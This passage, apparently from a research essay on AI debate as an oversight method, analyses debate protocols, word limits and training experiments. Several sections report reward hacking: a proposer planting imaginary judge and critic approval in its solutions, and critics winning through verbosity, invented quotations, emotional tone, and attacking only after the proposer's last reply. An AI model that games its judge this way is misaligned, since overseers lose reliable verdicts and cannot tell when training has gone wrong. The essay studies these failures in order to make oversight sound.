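- show that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case Alice loses
- pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and continue the debate there

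The human judge checks the claim they end on. If Alice was right about it, she wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 25% chance of choosing a paper she is wrong about. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error and wins.

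Bob needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which are true. Alice therefore gains nothing from knowing where the flaw in her argument is, since she no longer chooses where the debate goes. For a majority vote, an ordinary computer program can play Bob's part. Of the protocols that break a claim into subclaims, this one gives the best theoretical protection against a stronger liar.

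Each debate has only a modest chance of catching an error, so Bob needs to repeat them. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, the chance is at least 1/4³, or 1/64, per debate. An honest Alice always wins, so a single loss shows that her answer is wrong, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of seeing one. By comparison, checking everything in a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each step would take 970,299 checks.

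Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect the new arrangement to make training more stable, though they ran no experiments. Their guarantee also applies to each question separately, so Alice can't hide a few wrong answers among many right ones.

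They then prove that no protocol could do much better without using more information about how people make judgements. To be right 95% of the time in the three-level example, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least 58 times. In general, the minimum grows in proportion to ρ^d, as does the number of debates in their protocol. The minimum holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument from the start, so giving Alice more space to explain it wouldn't help. The minimum includes both the judgements Bob makes himself and those he asks people to make. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from a person, but the debaters must work out all the others.

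The new protocol covers the same stable arguments as the old one, so it still rejects a true argument that depends on every step. It also assumes that people can recognise when a set of subclaims supports a claim.

The proof assumes that the human judge is correct, so mistakes would be a problem in practice. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. A supervisor would have to either allow a few losses, which would take more debates, or ask several people to judge each final claim.

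### Are unequal roles better supported than equal ones?

In theory, unequal roles work better when a long argument has flaws that nobody can find. An honest debater may lose under equal roles, which require pointing to the flaw, but under unequal roles can succeed by estimating probabilities or choosing at random where to check. Only proofs support this, because the one experiment with prover-estimator debate failed before it could test the idea.

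The experiments support equal roles and equal budgets, but mostly on questions where the honest debater can quote a decisive passage. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges on such questions. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher reported that judges also became more accurate as a Llama model trained to debate grew stronger. These studies compared debate with methods such as consultancy, so they show that equal roles can work but not that they work better than unequal ones. Irving has said that experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

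*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that in most experiments the debaters have differed only in who speaks first. It recommends making one a proposer and the other a critic, which also suits open-ended tasks, where there are no two fixed answers to assign. One model has to write the program or research plan before the other can criticise it. The critic can ask for tests where errors seem likely, without first finding a particular error. This design is sensible for such tasks even if the theorems turn out to have little practical value.

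Which debater may need the larger budget depends on the resource. The theorem for prover-estimator debate allows Bob more computation than Alice, so an experiment that gave them equal amounts might not meet the theorem's conditions. But both protocols require much more text from Alice, who sets out the argument, than from Bob, who gives probabilities or picks a subclaim.

Neither protocol justifies giving the critic extra words to make up for rebuttals being longer than claims. In the example at the start, the honest debater needed 450 words to answer ten claims. But a critic given 450 words might be the dishonest debater. It could then make 30 false objections of 15 words each, and an honest proposer with 150 words could answer only three. Like a handicap for a weaker debater, the extra words would help the critic whether or not it was honest. Making the critic choose one objection at a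 time protects both sides better.

A direct comparison would use questions with known answers and the same model for both debaters. Some false arguments would contain an error that a debater could find, and others would be obfuscated. Experimenters would run each question both with equal roles and with a proposer and a critic, keeping total words and computation the same. They would also need true arguments of the same length and complexity, because otherwise a judge could score well by rejecting every complicated argument.

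## Do length limits still work once debaters are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have only prompted existing models to debate. Training tests the rules harder because reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model to make winning arguments more likely, whereas a prompted model writes much as it usually would. If the judge slightly favours longer arguments, the model being trained can learn to write longer ones without anyone telling it to.

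Instructions are a weak defence against this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic's prompt included instructions to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved like a critic prompted only to attack. Debaters would probably learn to exceed a word limit set only in the prompt in the same way if longer arguments won more often.

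### Caps, penalties and judge training

A hard cap cuts off or rejects any argument over the limit. It gives the debater no reason to be brief within that limit, so the debater learns to fill the space with whatever persuades the judge most, which may mean making more claims per word. If the cap cuts off the excess, the debater also has a reason to put its main point first.

A penalty lets the debater exceed the limit at a price. If the limit is L words and the debater writes w, its reward is:

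reward = share of judge votes − λ × max(0, w − L)

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each word over the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 words, λ is 0.002 and the judge votes eight times. A 150-word argument loses 0.1, while winning one more vote adds 0.125. The debater therefore learns to exceed the limit if the 50 extra words win it a vote. A penalty that keeps arguments within the limit early in training can fail later, when the debater has learned to use the extra words better. The penalty is also the same for a necessary explanation as for padding.

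Training the judge to ignore length would address the bias directly. Experimenters could reward the judge for giving the same verdict on an argument and a padded version of it. Padding would then not help a debater win, and both debaters could write as much as they needed. But a debater could still use the space to make more claims than its opponent could answer, or look for other weaknesses in the judge. None of the experiments described below trained a judge this way.

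### Self-play without a word limit

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to debate questions about the science fiction stories in QuALITY. Two copies of the model argued for assigned answers over two turns, speaking simultaneously in each. At each turn, one copy wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each version. They then trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in that copy's answer.

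The fully trained model beat the version it started from in 82.5% of matches, each made up of two debates with the sides swapped. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) on 433 questions. The debaters' reward never depended on which answer was correct, so the gain came from learning to win. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not clearly improve accuracy.

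In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, the prompts called for concise speeches but set no word limit. They report that the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version, but not whether its speeches became longer. The extra quotations could have replaced commentary or made the speeches longer, so the study can't show whether either side gained from length.

Two features of the training may have limited the length of speeches anyway. The starting model had learned from speeches written under length limits in studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The training method also discouraged the model from moving far from that starting point. Longer training with a weaker restraint might have produced longer speeches.

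The researchers also retrained the judge, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, to correct other faults. Before retraining, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The researchers trained it on people's verdicts and confidence in 1,611 debates and consultancies. If those people had favoured longer arguments, the judge would have learned to favour them too.

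Arnesen and colleagues showed the debaters' arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been retrained, to check whether the debaters had merely learned one judge's weaknesses. Across versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The debaters had therefore learned something that persuaded both judges, which could be better evidence or a weakness that both models share, such as a bias toward long arguments.

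### What happened when the critic could write freely?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides more direct evidence about length. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in those verdicts instead of doing the task better.

In the experiment, a proposer solves a competition mathematics problem and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, doesn't change during training. It votes eight times on whether the answer is right, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes, so if six votes accept the answer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

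The solution has no word limit. The critic receives a penalty for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but its private reasoning can be any length. The paper doesn't give the penalty per extra word.

In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. A post about the paper adds that solution accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins regardless of the solution, the proposer gets almost the same reward for right and wrong answers, so it has little incentive to find the right one.

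The researchers blame the judge's verbosity bias, but they published no figures from these runs and didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of extra objections.

With the limits in place, debate did better than training the proposer against the judge alone.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a word-limited critic | 4 | 74.7% |
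| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, and the paper overstates its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, training with a critic kept the proposer's accuracy near its peak, whereas without one, accuracy fell after the peak even as reward kept rising. On tasks without known answers, developers couldn't detect that fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

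The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts carry no information:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.73. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, and the judge now accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the proposer's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94 while the MCC falls to 0.34. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed high for much longer with one.

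Part of this difference may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer therefore had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge by any given step. But accuracy also leveled off at a higher peak than without a critic, so slower training probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Would a limit on the solution be enough?

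Without a critic, the proposer learned to write imaginary comments from the judge and from a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The real judge accepted one wrong solution, to a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, in which the imaginary critic found no errors and the imaginary judge found the logic clean.

The researchers also had the proposer write numbered steps, still without a critic, and penalised any step that exceeded a character limit, which might seem to remove the room for such material. Accuracy peaked lower than with unrestricted solutions and then fell faster. The proposer could still write many steps, so the whole solution had no length limit, but the result suggests that length rules don't replace an opponent.

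A short critique can be enough when the error is easy to identify. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer's answer depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root, and the judge rejected the answer. A subtler mistake might need more explanation than the limit allows, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. But at 150, the critic became more aggressive, used bold and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The paper reports no tests between 150 words and no limit, so the point at which the critic takes over is unknown. It also doesn't report the average length of critiques under each limit, which would show how often the critic accepted the penalty for exceeding it.

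### One, two and three turns

The same researchers compared showing the judge a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with both a critique and the proposer's rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, they found no advantage in adding the rebuttal. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself.

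With this judge, each turn added after the solution made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate. With all three turns, including the rebuttal, the solutions were nearly as accurate as in two-turn debates before the standard judge.

The rebuttal seems to have helped even though the debaters argued badly. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. In the three-turn version, the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than in the two-turn version.

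Something other than the chance to reply may have caused the improvement, because adding a rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word and the judge more text to read. Each debate trained only one turn, chosen at random, so the extra turn also cut the critic's share of the training from half to a third. The critic may therefore have learned more slowly how to mislead the judge.

Results on the value of rebuttals are mixed in studies that did not train the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge on programming and logic problems. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tested debate on 28 difficult questions, found that rebuttals raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

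Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to approximate training. For each question, its models wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then varied how strongly they selected among the solutions, critiques or rebuttals, and measured how often the winning solution was correct. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect.

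The group also tested whether debate helped only because it used more tokens. For comparison, it had the proposer work without a critic but with a thinking budget as large as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but not on the proofs. The comparison controls for how much the models write but not for how much the judge reads.

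The only length limit on its critics was an instruction to write one to three paragraphs, and they had no private reasoning. They sometimes listed several suspected flaws and then retracted them before finding a real one. By that point, the judge had reason to distrust them. Limiting the visible critique but not the private reasoning, as the August 2026 experiment did, lets the critic rule out mistaken objections before the judge sees them.

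### Does self-play keep the debaters matched?

Training can make one role much stronger than the other, even when copies of the same model play both. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the roles were almost identical, except that one debater had to defend a falsehood.

A proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while a critic reads the solution before choosing its objection. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this gives the critic a clear advantage with the paper's current judge. The unequal word limit makes the debate fairer by partly offsetting that advantage.

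The proposer should win as often as its solutions are right. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a perfect judge gives the proposer 75 wins. With an even split, the judge would have rejected at least 25 right solutions, a third of them. Adjusting a word limit until each side wins half the time would therefore make the verdicts less accurate. Even a matching win rate doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, because the judge could reject as many right solutions as it accepts wrong ones.

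The win rate can stay stable while both roles improve, so a stable rate doesn't show that training has finished. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Later proposers beat the same critics more often until about 40% of the way through training, while critics improved only until about 25%.

The critic may have stopped improving because the judge was hard to persuade with good arguments. In a separate test that rewarded the critic using the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when it had to persuade the judge of the right verdict. A critic can therefore know as much as the proposer and still fail to persuade the judge.

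Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. In the August 2026 experiment, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with none. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that adding a prompted critic often helped, but selecting its strongest critiques brought almost no further improvement.

The amount of optimisation could explain this. For each question, Arcadia Alignment chose among solutions the model could already write. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn tricks that work against a fixed critic on many questions. The group acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks, and that it may have applied too little optimisation for a stronger critic to matter.

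### When does a critic give the judge useful information?

The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training, so they couldn't show whether arguments grow longer when debaters learn from the verdicts. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic chose whether to agree with it, and both then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The main description of the format gives no word limit.

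The score was the average of how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, debate helped with three of the five pairs of models.

| Debater | Judge | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
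| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. In training, accepting a wrong solution would have rewarded the proposer for its mistake.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, other explanations are possible. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), says instead that the judge must be above some threshold of ability for debate to help.

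These critics were free to agree with a solution, so their disagreement gave the judge useful information. A critic that is rewarded more whenever the judge rejects a solution will learn to disagree every time. Its disagreement then carries no information, and the judge can use only its objections. Judges that repeat the critic's view without checking it are likely to be the easiest for a trained critic to exploit.

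### Why did debate training preserve one judge and mislead another?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its own study with a concurrent one that also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. In the concurrent study, the critic learned to mislead the judge. The solutions became more accurate, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more than they did without a critic. But both judges rejected a growing share of correct solutions.

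The critic did this with harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling correct solutions inadequate. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution first and attack it only in the final turn, after the proposer's last chance to reply. The researchers attribute the judge's mistakes to this tone and to the critic speaking last. They report no change in the length of its critiques.

Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, because the proposer benefits from being right as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the proposer still gains by being right, even though the judge rejects most of its right answers. Worse verdicts may be acceptable if developers use debate only for training and keep only the proposer, as in the August 2026 experiment, but not if they rely on the verdicts.

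The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results.

| | August 2026 experiment | Concurrent study |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's visible text | Penalty above 50 to 150 words | Cap of 768 tokens per turn |
| Private reasoning | No length limit | Cap of 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer in three-turn debates | Critic |
| Problems at the start | Many still unsolved | Mostly solved |
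| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |

A cap of 768 tokens allows almost 600 words, about four times the highest limit in the August 2026 experiment. That leaves room for a lot of repetition. The cap on private reasoning may also have made it harder for the critic to find real errors, leaving persuasion as the easier way to win.

The difficulty of the problems may matter as much as the length limit. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic can win only five debates honestly, and it can win more only if the judge makes a mistake. If 70 are right, it can win 30 by finding real errors. So as the proposer improves, training rewards the critic less for finding errors and more for inventing them.

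The critic having the last word is a less convincing explanation on its own, because critics also had it in the two-turn debates of the August 2026 experiment, where the judge's accuracy held up. But those critics had only one turn, so they couldn't first agree with a solution and then attack it.

The experiments changed all these things together, so the better result can't be attributed to the word limit alone. Researchers could separate the causes by training on easy and hard problems with critique limits of 100 and 600 words, keeping the models and turns the same. They would need to report critique length throughout training, and how often the judge rejected right solutions and accepted wrong ones. If short critiques protected the judge only on hard problems, a limit that worked early in training could fail as the proposer improved.
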